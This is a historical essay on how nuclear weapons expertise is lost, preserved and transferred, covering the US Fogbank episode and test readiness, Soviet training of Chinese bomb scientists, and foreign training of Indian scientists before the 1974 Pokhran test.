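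Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory concluded in 2021, as Ritchie reports, that the United States would struggle to meet the deadline for a nuclear test. The test teams had dispersed, first-hand knowledge had faded and much of the equipment had fallen into disuse. John Hopkins, a retired associate director of Los Alamos, thought the country would have to reinvent the whole process of testing. Geoffrey Steeves, of the US Air Force, counted 15 specialities that a test would need, from drilling and security to nuclear chemistry.

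But these judgements are mostly about full scientific tests. In 2017 the Department of Energy estimated that it could carry out a simple test in 6 to 10 months if the government waived some of the usual procedures, a fully instrumented test in 24 to 36 months, and a test to develop a new capability in 60 months. So the United States could probably still have set off an explosion fairly quickly, but it had lost, or nearly lost, the ability to learn much from one. A country testing its first bomb would mainly want to know whether it works, and could manage with much less instrumentation.

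### The trouble with Fogbank

The best-documented loss of American weapons knowledge is in manufacturing. Fogbank is the code name of a material in the W76, a warhead that the US Navy carries on submarines. The United States made Fogbank in the 1980s, closed the production facilities in the 1990s and later dismantled everything except a small pilot plant. In 2000, the government began a programme to extend the life of the W76 and needed to make Fogbank again.

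GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an official audit of the programme, found that the government no longer knew how to make the material Fogbank. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency responsible for the weapons, had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone with experience of it had retired or left. NNSA recognised this from the start and listed Fogbank among the highest risks to the programme. It planned to build a new plant early, practise in the pilot plant while it waited, and consider an alternative material.

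NNSA carried out each part of this plan late or incompletely. It wanted the new plant to start by March 2005, to allow two years for relearning the process. The plant, the site's first new manufacturing facility in 30 years, opened about a year late after a dispute over safety rules. NNSA used the pilot plant from 2000 to 2003 and then moved the money to other weapons, though it paid for more work there in 2004. It dropped the idea of an alternative to Fogbank because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. A review of an earlier warhead programme had already warned that such reasoning was often wrong.

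In March 2007, NNSA discovered problems with the final batches of Fogbank. It launched an emergency effort to fix them but still missed its September 2007 target for the first refurbished warhead, which it completed a year later. The problems cost $69 million. NNSA spent $22 million on solving them, $23 million on developing an alternative material, and $24 million on keeping the assembly plant on standby, partly so that its technicians would not lose their skills.

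The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation denied that the delay confirmed fears about lost expertise, arguing that the audit showed terrible management rather than a lack of technical skill. This view has considerable merit. GAO found that the delay in opening the plant almost exactly matched the delay to the warhead, and it thought better management might have avoided the extra cost.

But the audit also states that NNSA had lost the knowledge. If anyone had kept proper records or the experienced staff had still been there, NNSA would not have needed to set aside two years for relearning. Poor management then raised the cost of a problem that the loss of knowledge had created.

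Fogbank suggests that manufacturing knowledge can fade much faster than in MacKenzie and Spinardi's example of two generations. NNSA lost it within about 20 years, while the laboratories were open and the weapon was still in service. But the loss was temporary, and NNSA was making refurbished warheads again eight years after the programme began. The $69 million was about 2 per cent of the programme's estimated cost in 2009, though it did not include building the new plant. A poorer country would have found this harder, but it would be less likely to need such a specialised material in a simple bomb.

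### Records, retired designers and simulation

MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in 1995 that retirements were quickly shrinking the small group of experienced American designers. An obvious response is to record what they know before they leave. Some of it will be hard to write down, as the designer who gave up on his textbook found, but Fogbank shows how useful even ordinary notes might have been.

Buffett asked whether Livermore was doing enough to preserve this knowledge. She concluded that it lacked both a working environment in which people of different generations worked closely together and a data system that captured tacit knowledge. Her assessment deserves limited weight because she was an Air Force nurse writing a student paper at the Air War College. She also claimed that neither the Department of Energy nor the Department of Defense had recognised the danger, although Congress had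 set up a commission on maintaining nuclear weapons expertise in 1996, and reports in the following years criticised the Department of Energy for struggling to attract and retain senior staff.

The laboratories also had the results of hundreds of past tests. Designers had always checked new computer programs against old results, and would not rely on a program until it could predict them. They could continue this practice after 1992, but only people who understand how the old data was produced can interpret it. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson (2005) describes scientists trying to make sense of test data from the 1950s and 1960s that had long sat in filing cabinets, and converting old programs to run on new machines. This work trains scientists to interpret explosions, but doesn't teach them how to produce one.

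Buffett rejects the view that better technology now passes on enough knowledge without tests, but the Fogbank audit contains evidence for it. In 2000, computer models at Los Alamos could not show conclusively that an alternative material would behave like Fogbank. By 2007 the models had improved enough to give GAO's interviewees more confidence in an alternative, so NNSA had a possible way to do without a skill it had lost.

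Simulation is probably most reliable for weapons close to designs the laboratories have already tested, because designers can check the program against the old results. Designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a program sometimes gave the right answer without anyone knowing why. An experienced designer might be more likely than a newcomer to distrust such a program when the design changed. The United States has not tested a new design since 1992, so nobody can show whether younger experts are better or worse judges than the people they replaced.

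In a 2012 article that Ritchie discusses, Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, and Christopher Henke describe the programme that replaced testing as a repair of the whole weapons system. The government gave the laboratories the new purpose of looking after existing weapons, paid for new equipment, and reorganised the institutions that produced weapons knowledge around modelling and simulation. Sims and Henke argue that such knowledge always needs this kind of maintenance and revision, even when the weapons hardly change.

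This suggests that tacit knowledge need not be either passed on intact or lost, since it can change a good deal and still serve its purpose. But it does not refute MacKenzie and Spinardi, because the repair took massive investment from a government determined to keep its weapons. Their thesis concerns what would happen if that effort stopped.

### Taking a weapons complex apart

Ritchie asks what it would take to make nuclear disarmament irreversible. He treats the erosion of skill as one part of taking apart a nuclear weapons complex, the network of factories, laboratories, people, institutions and ideas that keeps a country armed. The network lasts only if somebody funds it, trains recruits, refurbishes the weapons and persuades politicians that the weapons still matter.

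He borrows Koretsky's distinction between weak and strong decline. In weak decline, a country has stopped making or using a technology but still has everything it needs to start again. In strong decline, the materials may be gone, the people who knew how to use them may have retired or died, and whatever remains no longer works together. A country can recover from strong decline, but only with great difficulty.

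Ritchie finds the beginnings of such a decline in the United States in the 1990s. Senior officials lost interest in nuclear weapons after the Cold War, and military officers had less reason to make a career of them. The closure of the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado left the government little choice but to end production of the W88, another submarine warhead, and officials estimated that moving the lost capabilities elsewhere would take at least 12 years. Safety violations also halted the processing of uranium components in Tennessee from 1994 until the late 1990s.

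The government then acted to stop the decline. Ritchie concludes that a weapons complex would deteriorate without such an effort, and that a disarmed country would struggle to keep one ready for a quick revival. This seems right, particularly given the trouble with test readiness. But the same history shows that a government can recover a good deal of what it has lost if it changes its mind while the institutions still exist, and this country never intended to disarm. Ritchie admits that his analysis is speculative, because no established nuclear power has yet given up its weapons, although South Africa comes close.

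Ritchie therefore treats irreversibility as a matter of degree. At one end, a country has dismantled its bombs but kept the parts and the factories. Further along, it has given up the means of production as well, and at the far end it might also restrict or close its civilian reactors and fuel plants. Even then, he accepts that a state determined to rebuild its weapons, whatever the time and cost, could probably do so.

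Ritchie thinks a disarmed country would find it much easier to return to a simple fission bomb that an aircraft could carry than to a small thermonuclear warhead for a long-range missile. Much of the skill that the American laboratories have struggled to preserve is for advanced weapons, and a country that wanted only a simple bomb could do without it.

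## Chinese physicists and Soviet training

Chinese scientists had little time to forget what they had learned through foreign cooperation. The Soviet Union began helping China with atomic energy in 1955 and withdrew its last nuclear advisers in August 1960. The institutes where the advisers had taught kept working, and China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. It is hard to say how much of the knowledge behind that bomb was Soviet, because several of the leading physicists had earned doctorates in Berlin, Paris, Britain or the United States before they met a Soviet adviser.

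### From peaceful aid to weapons aid

Mao Zedong asked for help with nuclear weapons when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, visited Beijing in October 1954. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012), which draws on Chinese and Russian archives, memoirs and interviews, reports that the request surprised Khrushchev. He replied that the Soviet Union already protected China, and offered only a small research reactor for training. Shen and Xia believe he offered even that only because he wanted Mao's support in the struggle to succeed Stalin.

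Chinese leaders meant to build a bomb from the start. They approved a weapons programme in January 1955. Three months later, the Soviet Union agreed to build a research reactor and a cyclotron near Beijing and to train Chinese physicists and technicians. Ivan Arkhipov, the chief Soviet adviser in China, later wrote in a memoir that the Chinese repeatedly said they mainly wanted to learn how to extract material for a bomb. The Soviet government did not respond. The aid was officially peaceful, but officials in Moscow can't have had much doubt that the trainees were meant to help build a bomb.

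Khrushchev changed his policy in 1957, after Mao had backed him against his rivals in Moscow. In an agreement of 15 October, the Soviet Union promised to help China build a complete atomic industry. It would sell equipment for enriching uranium, supply the uranium compound needed to start the enrichment plant, and provide a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints.

China was short of people as well as equipment. Premier Zhou Enlai told his colleagues in January 1955 that the work would need at least 300 to 500 specialists and that China had too few. He also wanted to free the existing experts from administration. Qian Sanqiang, for example, directed the Beijing physics institute at the centre of China's nuclear research while serving as secretary general of the Academy of Sciences and vice-chairman of a youth federation.

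### Chinese scientists at Dubna

China was a founding member of JINR, the joint institute at Dubna, and paid 20 per cent of its costs. Shen and Xia write that many noted Chinese physicists did research there, but give no number. Under the institute's rules, every member state received the research results, but a country that sent people also gained experience of the work.

Wang Ganchang, the best known of the Chinese at Dubna, arrived in 1956 and became a vice-director. He helped create a propane bubble chamber for the institute's large accelerator. Fast particles left trails of bubbles in the chamber's liquid. His group analysed more than 40,000 photographs and found the anti-sigma-minus hyperon, a short-lived antiparticle heavier than the proton. JINR's *Remembering Founders* (2022) dates the discovery to 1959, but its *Dedicated to Wang Ganchang's birthday* (2023) gives 1960.

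Wang then joined the bomb project and led its experimental work, according to Siegfried Hecker's *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). JINR says he left for China on 22 December 1960, but Shen and Xia, citing a history of the Beijing institute, put his departure in February of that year. If JINR is right, he stayed four months after the last nuclear advisers left China, so the quarrel between the two governments did not immediately end their joint research.

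At Dubna Wang would have learned to run a large group and to use equipment that China did not have. This was presumably useful in a weapons laboratory, although finding a hyperon did not teach him to build a bomb. But he was already an experienced experimenter, so it is difficult to say what his years at Dubna added. In 1952 he had gone to the Korean front with a Geiger counter to find out whether the Americans had fired atomic shells, and the fragments showed no extra radioactivity (Zuoyue Wang, 2010, *Physics in China in the Context of the Cold War, 1949-1976*).

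The theorist Zhou Guangzhao is a better example of a scientist Dubna helped shape, because he had no foreign doctorate when he went there. He praised the laboratory for its unrestrained debates and for how quickly it absorbed results from the rest of the world. By the mid-1960s he was deputy director of the theoretical division at China's nuclear weapons institute, according to *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang, 2024).

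Zhou praised a way of working, which is close to what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge. It would have helped a group of theorists who had to design a weapon and could not look up the answer. However, Zhou could also have learned it from Chinese colleagues who had worked in Western laboratories, so even his case does not isolate the effect of Dubna.

### Learning from Soviet engineers in China

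Most of the training probably took place in China. Shen and Xia report that about 260 Chinese gained training and experience in nuclear engineering and design between July 1955 and the end of 1959. This figure covers training in both countries, without a separate count of those who went to Soviet institutes and plants, and excludes physicists who went to do research.

In April 1956 the Communist Party's Central Committee ordered about 10,000 people into atomic energy work, including 2,462 new university graduates and 5,055 workers. The existing staff among them were to start learning at once under Soviet experts. The text of the order survives, so the size of the plan is certain, but it doesn't record how many people turned up or how much they learned.

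Evgeny Vorobyev, a close aide of the physicist who had led the Soviet bomb programme, came to the Beijing institute in May 1957 with about a dozen specialists. They wrote courses, taught the staff to study enriched uranium and plutonium, and supervised experiments on the new reactor. The Soviets also helped the Chinese obtain a small amount of plutonium.

Shen and Xia repeat a claim that the institute had about 60 nuclear physicists when Vorobyev arrived and 6,000 when he left in November 1959. The figure of 6,000 is hard to believe as a count of physicists, because Zuoyue Wang puts the institute's whole scientific staff at 550 at the end of 1957, including only about 20 senior researchers. It probably includes technicians, workers and administrators.

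The evidence is better for a single machine, a cyclotron at Lanzhou in north-western China. *Soviet Aid and the Construction of the Lanzhou Cyclotron* (Su and Tian, 2021) reconstructs its history from the archives of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Soviet Union supplied the design and the most important components, and nine Soviet specialists arrived between September 1959 and March 1960 to guide the installation. All were engineers or technicians, not physicists, and one had 25 years of experience. Su and Tian compare their relationship with the Chinese engineers to that of expert and student.

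Soviet specialists often gave advice that is hard to get from a drawing. One visiting specialist, Gusev, noticed that a crack in the protective wall ran through to a corridor, where it might have exposed technicians to too much radiation, and suggested how to fill it. He also warned that the base of the main magnets might sink and tilt the equipment.

Gusev then found that the builders had left out or misplaced many parts the Soviet design required in the main hall. They had followed drawings from a Chinese design institute and did not realise they had to report every change. Like the Japanese physicists who copied Berkeley's makeshift repairs, they could not tell which details mattered, but they left out necessary details rather than copying unnecessary ones.

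China also depended on the Soviet Union for parts. Yang Chengzhong, the head of the Lanzhou laboratory, hoped Chinese scientists would acquire the technology by building the machine. China planned to make some of the equipment itself to save foreign currency, but it repeatedly asked the Soviet side to take over high-precision items.

### What the advisers could say

Estimates of the number of Soviet nuclear advisers vary widely. A former vice-minister of the Second Ministry of Machine Building, which ran China's nuclear industry, recalled more than 1,000, but he published this about four decades later. Russian sources give 640. Chinese historians have counted 233 who came to work on the initial design and construction of nuclear plants between July 1955 and the end of 1959. These figures may be compatible, since they seem to cover different jobs and periods. The evidence probably doesn't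 support a total more precise than several hundred.

The advisers did not always know what they were free to say. A 1957 report to the Soviet leadership described some who were so afraid of revealing secrets that they kept quiet or repeated what the Chinese had already read in newspapers. Vorobyev wanted to answer his colleagues' questions but had to protect the secrets of the Soviet nuclear submarine programme.

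In 1958 the Soviet Union sent weapons scientists to China to explain the bomb. Nikolay Pavlov, a senior official in the Soviet atomic ministry, told the scientists that the Chinese wanted to produce a bomb and "we should tell them how to do it". But each scientist could lecture only on the part of a 1951 Soviet bomb that he had been responsible for. Soviet leaders rejected a proposal to share a more advanced design.

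Shen and Xia name three of the lecturers. Viktor Gavrilov explained the general physics of the bomb, including critical mass and the blast wave. Evgeny Negin, from the main Soviet weapons laboratory, described the design of the explosive charge. Nikolay Maslov drew the charge inside its ballistic case and explained what the automatic equipment did. The lecturers later thought the Chinese had got all they wanted within the limits Moscow set. Much of this account comes from an article Negin wrote with a colleague, so he knew what had happened but was also judging his own lectures.

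These lectures complicate MacKenzie and Spinardi's view that China built its bomb without working with people from an earlier programme, because Chinese scientists did hear from experienced weapons designers. But a few lectures are much less than the years of apprenticeship that the American designers described, and the Chinese never received the teaching model, which would have shown them how the parts fitted together.

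According to a Russian oral history, the model bomb sat under guard in sealed railway cars for months while Soviet officials waited for an order to send it. Khrushchev decided against sending it. In a letter of 20 June 1959, Soviet leaders told the Chinese that Western governments might find out, which could wreck the nuclear test ban talks. They also said China would not need the model for at least two years, because it had no fissile material yet. China code-named its first bomb 596, after the year and month of the letter.

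### Where the leaders had trained

The leaders of the Chinese programme had mostly learned physics in the West. The table lists some of the senior scientists and their foreign training or contacts after their doctorates.

| Scientist | Doctorate | Later foreign training or contact | Role in the nuclear programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qian Sanqiang | Paris | Bristol, about three months in 1945; Soviet advisers in Beijing | Directed the Beijing institute; deputy minister for the nuclear industry |
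| Wang Ganchang | Berlin | Dubna, 1956–1960 | Led experimental work on the bomb |
| Peng Huanwu | Edinburgh | Soviet advisers in Beijing | Deputy director of the weapons institute; led early hydrogen bomb research |
| Deng Jiaxian | Purdue, Indiana | Soviet advisers in Beijing | Headed the theoretical division that designed the first bomb |
| Zhao Zhongyao | California Institute of Technology | Soviet advisers in Beijing | Deputy director of the Beijing institute; headed a university department that trained technical staff |
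| Yang Chengzhong | Liverpool | Soviet engineers at Lanzhou | Led the laboratory whose cyclotron served hydrogen bomb research |
| Zhou Guangzhao | None abroad | Dubna | Deputy director of the theoretical division |

Only Zhou fits the label "Soviet-trained" at all well. Liu and Sun (2025), in *Sino-British Scientific Interactions and the Early Development of China's Nuclear Industry*, found that seven of the 23 scientists China honoured for its nuclear weapons, missiles and first satellite had trained in Britain. The seven include missile and electronics specialists, as well as Qian, who spent three months at Bristol, so the count somewhat overstates Britain's contribution to the bomb.

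Western training could be as practical as the lessons from Soviet engineers. Yang had learned to build, run and maintain cyclotrons at Liverpool, which had Britain's first. Cheng Kaijia, another physicist with an Edinburgh doctorate, took charge of the nuclear test site in 1962. Zhang Peilin did his doctoral research in a metallurgy laboratory at Sheffield and later worked on nuclear materials and fuels. Zhao brought parts for a particle accelerator home from the United States in 1950, although American forces in Japan detained him for more than a month on the way.

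However, a list of leaders overstates the importance of Western training to the programme as a whole. Anyone senior enough to run a division in the late 1950s had probably finished studying before Soviet training was available. According to Zuoyue Wang, about two dozen nuclear physicists returned from the United States and Europe to join the Beijing institute in its first seven or so years. They were few compared with the institute's scientific staff of 550 in 1957, and fewer still compared with the thousands of technicians and workers in the new plants. The staff and workers learned mainly in China, from the returning physicists and Soviet specialists, and few are named in the histories.

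### After the advisers left

The Soviet Union recalled its experts from the Beijing institute in June 1960, and by 23 August the last of its advisers had left the Chinese nuclear industry. They took important blueprints with them, although some left documents for their Chinese colleagues.

The Soviet Union had promised to help with 30 nuclear industrial projects, but only nine were complete that September. Sixteen had complete or nearly complete designs, and thirteen had most or all of their equipment. Another nine shut down because they lacked Soviet equipment and materials. Shen and Xia write that Chinese engineers often had to start projects over because they had not mastered the key technology.

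The Lanzhou cyclotron was one of the projects that survived. The Soviet engineers there had orders to take the technical data home, but Su and Tian found that most of them put their professional responsibility first. Chinese physicists then took over and finished the machine in 1963, using the documents the Soviet team had left. This suggests that the physicists had learned a good deal, although they also had a nearly finished building and a batch of Soviet machinery.

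The Chinese had been preparing to study a Soviet bomb and now had to design their own. They had founded the weapons institute in 1958 to receive the Soviet data, with Deng Jiaxian in charge of the technical preparations. Its staff began their own research on the atomic bomb in early 1960. After the advisers left, the government moved Wang Ganchang, Peng Huanwu and Zhu Guangya into the project full-time. *Controlled Exchanges* (Zuoyue Wang, 2019) describes Zhu as the project's technical leader. Over several years, more than 1,000 scientists and technicians followed from the Beijing institute.

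Deng submitted a preliminary theoretical design in March 1963, about three years after the work began. The three physicists in the Nth Country Experiment took about as long, working part-time and without lectures from weapons designers. The comparison is rough, since the Chinese needed a design they could build and explode, but it offers little evidence that the Soviet lectures saved much time.

The first Chinese bomb had a uranium core, so China also needed highly enriched uranium. Producing it meant solving many problems that had little to do with weapons. For example, the machines that separated uranium isotopes needed special fluorine oils as lubricants, which chemists in Shanghai and elsewhere could no longer order from Moscow. Huang Weiyuan, who led research on the oils, visited British universities and the company Imperial Chemical Industries in October 1963 to study fluorine chemistry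 and its nuclear uses. His trip came too late to help much with the first test, but it shows that China turned back to the West for knowledge once Soviet help had ended.

Zhang describes how Chinese scientists dealt with incomplete Soviet information when they turned to the hydrogen bomb. Liu Jie, the minister responsible for the nuclear industry, had asked the leader of the Soviet experts how a hydrogen bomb differed from an atomic bomb, but none of the answers satisfied him. The Chinese had a Soviet design known as the "layer cake", which alternated shells of fissionable material with fusion fuel. Nobody has established how they obtained it. Some of the data were missing, so Peng had to collect new information to complete the model.

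After about a year of work, Peng's group concluded that the layer cake could not lead to a true hydrogen bomb. Designers tried it again in 1965 and found that a heavier, more powerful version still got too little of its energy from fusion. The Soviet Union had tested the layer cake only once, in 1953, and a Soviet designer could probably have explained its limits in a short conversation. In Collins's terms, the Chinese lacked a piece of relational tacit knowledge.

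They then looked for another principle in foreign journals and newspapers. At one workshop, Zhou Guangzhao brought a pile of magazines and pointed out that the nuclear missiles in the photographs were long cylinders, not the large spheres that a layer-cake design would need. China tested its first hydrogen bomb on 28 December 1966, a little over two years after its first atomic bomb.

### How much the Soviet Union contributed

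Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the Soviet help it received under six nuclear agreements. These covered almost every stage, from uranium mining to the test site, and no other country would have offered such help. Their conclusion seems right about the date, but it does not show that China could never have built a bomb alone. It also rests on factories and equipment at least as much as on training.

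Khrushchev went further on 3 October 1964, less than two weeks before the test, when he told a group of Japanese politicians that the Soviet Union had taught the Chinese how to build the bomb and kept no secrets from them. Liu Yanqiong and Liu Jifeng of China's National University of Defense Technology reject this in a 2009 study that Shen and Xia quote. They argue that the Soviet Union passed on advanced technology for the research reactor but not for the gaseous diffusion plant. Such a plant enriches uranium by forcing it as a gas through a porous barrier, and the Soviet Union also withheld the barrier technology.

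Soviet specialists were installing equipment at the Lanzhou enrichment plant until July 1960, but China presumably received the machinery without learning how to make its most important part. If so, the gap Liu and Liu identified was serious, because the first bomb depended on enriched uranium. They also found that China had to solve the design, process and equipment problems of its nuclear fuel element plant on its own.

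Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, thinks the split with the Soviet Union put the Chinese weapons programme on a successful course that would have been unlikely if China had continued to rely on Soviet help. He states this in a single sentence and does not argue for it, but some evidence supports it.

Zuoyue Wang observes that in the early 1950s, reliance on Soviet technical aid made China's own scientists seem less important to the government. After the break, they went from assisting Soviet advisers to being the chief designers. The party needed them too much to leave them under local officials, who had sent some of them to do farm work, and it promised scientists five full days of each six-day week for their work. The experience at Lanzhou also supports Hecker, since China was slow to make difficult parts as long as it could ask for Soviet ones.

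Hecker's judgement is doubtful for the first bomb, though. With the teaching model, a full set of data and working factories, China would surely have tested a bomb at least as quickly. Zhou Enlai did allow eight years for the bomb in July 1959, and the test came in just over five, but he may simply have been cautious. Hecker's view is more convincing for the hydrogen bomb, where Soviet information led to a dead end and Chinese theorists had to find the principle themselves.

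After China shelled the island of Jinmen in 1958 without warning Moscow, Khrushchev no longer wanted it to master nuclear technology soon; Shen and Xia report his position as "the later the better" unless relations improved. Even if cooperation had continued, China might have waited years for equipment and answers. By 1959, however, the Soviet Union had already trained many of the people and built much of the industry. Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy in Beijing, later called the refusal to send the model bomb a blunder, because it came too late to stop the Chinese programme and left Moscow without leverage over it.

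## Indian scientists trained under Atoms for Peace

The United States, Canada, Britain and France trained Indian scientists for peaceful work. Unlike China, India had no foreign partner that promised to help it build a bomb. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a plutonium device under the desert at Pokhran, in Rajasthan, and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion.

The programme behind the test was older than Atoms for Peace. Homi Bhabha, a physicist with a Cambridge doctorate, founded the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research in Bombay in 1945 and became the first chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission in 1948. The National Security Archive records a nuclear cooperation agreement with France in 1951, two years before Eisenhower's speech.

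Bhabha was short of specialists, however. *Briefings on Nuclear Technology In India* (Iyengar, 2009) is a memoir-like history of the programme by P. K. Iyengar, a physicist who worked on the 1974 device and later chaired the commission. He lists fields in which India had no laboratory in the 1950s, including detailed reactor design, the chemistry of plutonium and the separation of nuclear material from used fuel rods. Bhabha's new research centre at Trombay, on the edge of Bombay, had to build up all of these fields, and the American schools taught several.

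### What the American schools taught

Fifteen Indians attended the Argonne school between 1955 and 1960. According to GAO, the school covered how to produce reactor materials, manufacture components, design and run power stations, and process irradiated materials. Students could specialise in one of several areas, including the design and operation of plants for processing radioactive materials. A chemical engineer who chose that area would have studied much of what a country needs to know to recover plutonium from used fuel.

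The Argonne institute that replaced the school taught much the same subjects at a higher level, with more individual research. It admitted 50 Indians between 1960 and 1965, about a fifth of its foreign students, and only Japan sent more. It taught the metallurgy of reactor metals and two methods of reprocessing used fuel, among other subjects. Pyrometallurgical reprocessing treats the fuel at high temperatures, usually as molten metal or salt. Volatility separation turns some of the fuel's elements into gases that chemists can draw off.

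Only eight Indians attended the Oak Ridge School of Reactor Technology, which admitted foreigners from 1959 to 1965. The school took people with a first degree in science or engineering and began training them as nuclear engineers. They spent nine months in classes, then three months practicing how to run reactors or assess their hazards. A January 1962 brochure lists enrichment, reprocessing, the hazards of handling plutonium, and high-temperature metallurgy among the topics. By 1979, GAO found it hard to judge how deeply the school had taught them.

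### How many Indians trained in the United States

Far more Indians worked in American laboratories than attended the schools. The table gives GAO's figures.

| Place | Period | Indians | Who they were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argonne school | 1955–1960 | 15 | Students of general nuclear science and engineering |
| Argonne institute | 1960–1965 | 50 | Advanced and postdoctoral students |
| Oak Ridge school | 1959–1965 | 8 | Students on a one-year reactor course |
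| Research at US atomic laboratories | 1955–February 1977 | 1,367 | Employees, temporary staff and guests, in any field |

The last figure was about a tenth of the total for all countries outside the Soviet bloc, second only to Britain's. It is easy to misread because the laboratories also did much research unrelated to nuclear energy. GAO estimated that about 10 per cent of foreign researchers at Oak Ridge had worked on subjects that could be of indirect use to a weapons programme, such as reactor metallurgy and neutron physics. If the same share applied to Indians at all the laboratories, that would be roughly 140 people. The true number could be well above or below this, since GAO did not break down the Indian total by subject.

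Some of these people never took their knowledge home. GAO interviewed 36 foreigners doing nuclear research at three laboratories, and they typically said they planned to become American citizens. But the figures also leave out Indians who took nuclear engineering degrees at American universities. The US government did not count those students by country.

Accounts of the Indian programme often give a figure of about 1,100 trainees instead. This cannot cover all training up to 1977, because the research figure alone is higher. The smaller count most likely stops earlier, perhaps around the 1974 test. If Indians had arrived at a steady rate, about 1,200 of the 1,367 would have come by then, which is close enough to 1,100 that both figures could have come from similar records. But this is a guess, and the smaller count may also define a trainee differently. Either way, most of the people in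 it must have been researchers, because the three schools together had only 73 Indian students.

### Training in Canada and Britain

Canada's training was more closely tied to the plant that India would use. In 1955 Canada agreed to supply a reactor, later known as Cirus, based on one at its Chalk River laboratory. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Raja Ramanna* (1987), recorded for an American television series, Ramanna, the physicist who led the 1974 team, said that "a lot of people" had gone to Canada for training in science and in operating reactors. Neither he nor Iyengar says how many went.

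The Indian operators presumably practised at Chalk River on a reactor much like the one they would run at home, but their training did not cover everything. When India held a grand opening for Cirus, with the prime minister present, the reactor was not working. Bacteria had grown in the warm cooling water and clogged the system. The Canadians had never had this problem in their own climate, so they could not have taught anyone to deal with it. According to Iyengar, it took some time to find the cause and purify the water.

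Ramanna thought British assistance was "not very much", apart from the enriched uranium for Apsara, India's first reactor. Indian engineers built the control and cooling systems themselves and tried to finish before a similar reactor in Britain. Apsara started up first, in August 1956, by one month according to Ramanna and by a few months according to Iyengar. But Ramanna was talking about official aid to the programme. British universities had already trained some of the people who ran it, including Bhabha and Ramanna himself.

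### The scientists behind the 1974 test

Homi Sethna, Ramanna, Iyengar and Rajagopala Chidambaram appear in most accounts of the test. None of the four is known to have received his main training in an Atoms for Peace course.

Sethna was a chemical engineer who earned a master's degree from the University of Michigan in the 1940s, before Atoms for Peace existed. He led the construction of the reprocessing plant at Trombay and chaired the Atomic Energy Commission at the time of the test. His career is the best evidence that American education helped India build the bomb, but he received that education as an ordinary university student.

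Ramanna took his doctorate in nuclear physics at King's College London, also in the 1940s. In 1974 he directed the Trombay centre and had overall charge of the group that prepared the test. He told WGBH very little about this work, and when the interviewer asked for more about the test, he replied that he had said enough.

Iyengar studied physics in Kerala and joined the Tata Institute in 1952. DNA India's *Ex-Atomic Energy Commission chairman PK Iyengar passes away* reports that the Trombay centre soon sent him to Chalk River, where he worked with Bertram Brockhouse, a future Nobel laureate. They used neutron beams to study how atoms vibrate in crystals. This was basic research, far from weapons work, but it would have made him an expert in measuring neutrons. He later led the team that built Purnima, India's first plutonium-fuelled reactor, and helped lead the physics work on the device.

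Chidambaram, the youngest of the four, took his doctorate at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. For the test, he studied how plutonium behaves under very high pressure, which designers need to know to predict what an implosion will do. He did this work, one of the most specialised parts of the physics, without a foreign degree.

The four leaders relied on a much larger organisation. Iyengar writes that the Trombay laboratories had learned to make and shape plutonium metal in the late 1960s. Reactor physicists there already had computer programs for small plutonium cores, and other staff developed the neutron source to start the chain reaction. A defence laboratory at Chandigarh helped develop the explosive charges, and army engineers dug the shaft.

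Iyengar calls the whole exercise "a small deviation from the normal work" of many scientists and engineers at Trombay. This is fair for the plutonium and reactor physics but not for the explosives, which is presumably why Trombay needed the defence laboratory. The disciplines on GAO's list overlap just as unevenly with the work the exercise required.

Ramanna, by contrast, said that reactors and explosives shared only nuclear materials and basic physics and were otherwise "entirely different". Each man had a reason for his account. In 1987 India still maintained that its test had been peaceful, while in 2009 Iyengar was arguing that foreign restrictions had failed and that India should keep its right to test.

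### Purnima and the visit to Dubna

Purnima was a small test reactor that produced almost no heat. It ran on fast neutrons, so it contained nothing to slow them down before they split more atoms. Neutrons in a plutonium bomb are also fast, so physicists could use the reactor to compare their calculations with a real plutonium core. It used about 22 kilograms of plutonium and first sustained a chain reaction on 18 May 1972, exactly two years before the Pokhran test. Iyengar includes it among the developments at Trombay that led to the test.

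A common account traces Purnima to a visit to Dubna, in the Soviet Union, where Indian physicists saw a pulsed fast reactor and came home wanting one like it. JINR had operated the reactor since 1960, and it released neutrons in short bursts, which are useful for research.

The technical record is consistent with this. Iyengar, Basu and colleagues (1979) describe Purnima as a mock-up of a pulsed fast reactor that India planned to build at Kalpakkam, on its south-eastern coast. An official history by India's Department of Atomic Energy also connects Purnima with a pulsed fast reactor. So the Indian physicists had in mind the type of machine that Dubna had.

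The record does not confirm that the visit led to Purnima. The department presents the reactor as the logical next step in a long-standing plan to use plutonium as fuel in the second stage of India's power programme. Iyengar's chapter on the Indian effort says the reactor was for studying the problems of fast reactors, and does not mention Dubna. India would probably have built a plutonium test reactor anyway, although the visit may well have suggested the pulsed design.

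Even if the story is true, it has little to do with training. India was not a member of JINR, and a short visit is very different from the years Wang Ganchang spent there. The visitors would have gained an idea and perhaps some useful details, which they could use because they already understood reactors.

### What came from equipment, materials and published papers

The plutonium for India's 1974 test is easier to trace than the skills. The Nuclear Museum, an American history project, states that the Cirus reactor made most of it. The United States supplied the heavy water that Cirus needed to run on natural uranium. Without Cirus, the scientists at Trombay would not have had enough plutonium for the test, whatever they had learned abroad.

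India could probably have built a plutonium reactor without Canada's help, but it would have taken longer and the reactor might have worked badly at first. India helped make the first load of fuel for Cirus, the reactor Canada supplied, and afterwards supplied all of its fuel. Iyengar also recalls that Bhabha set up a workshop to machine graphite for Apsara when other countries were building graphite reactors to make plutonium. He thinks Bhabha may have wanted to do the same, and that the Canadian offer made it unnecessary.

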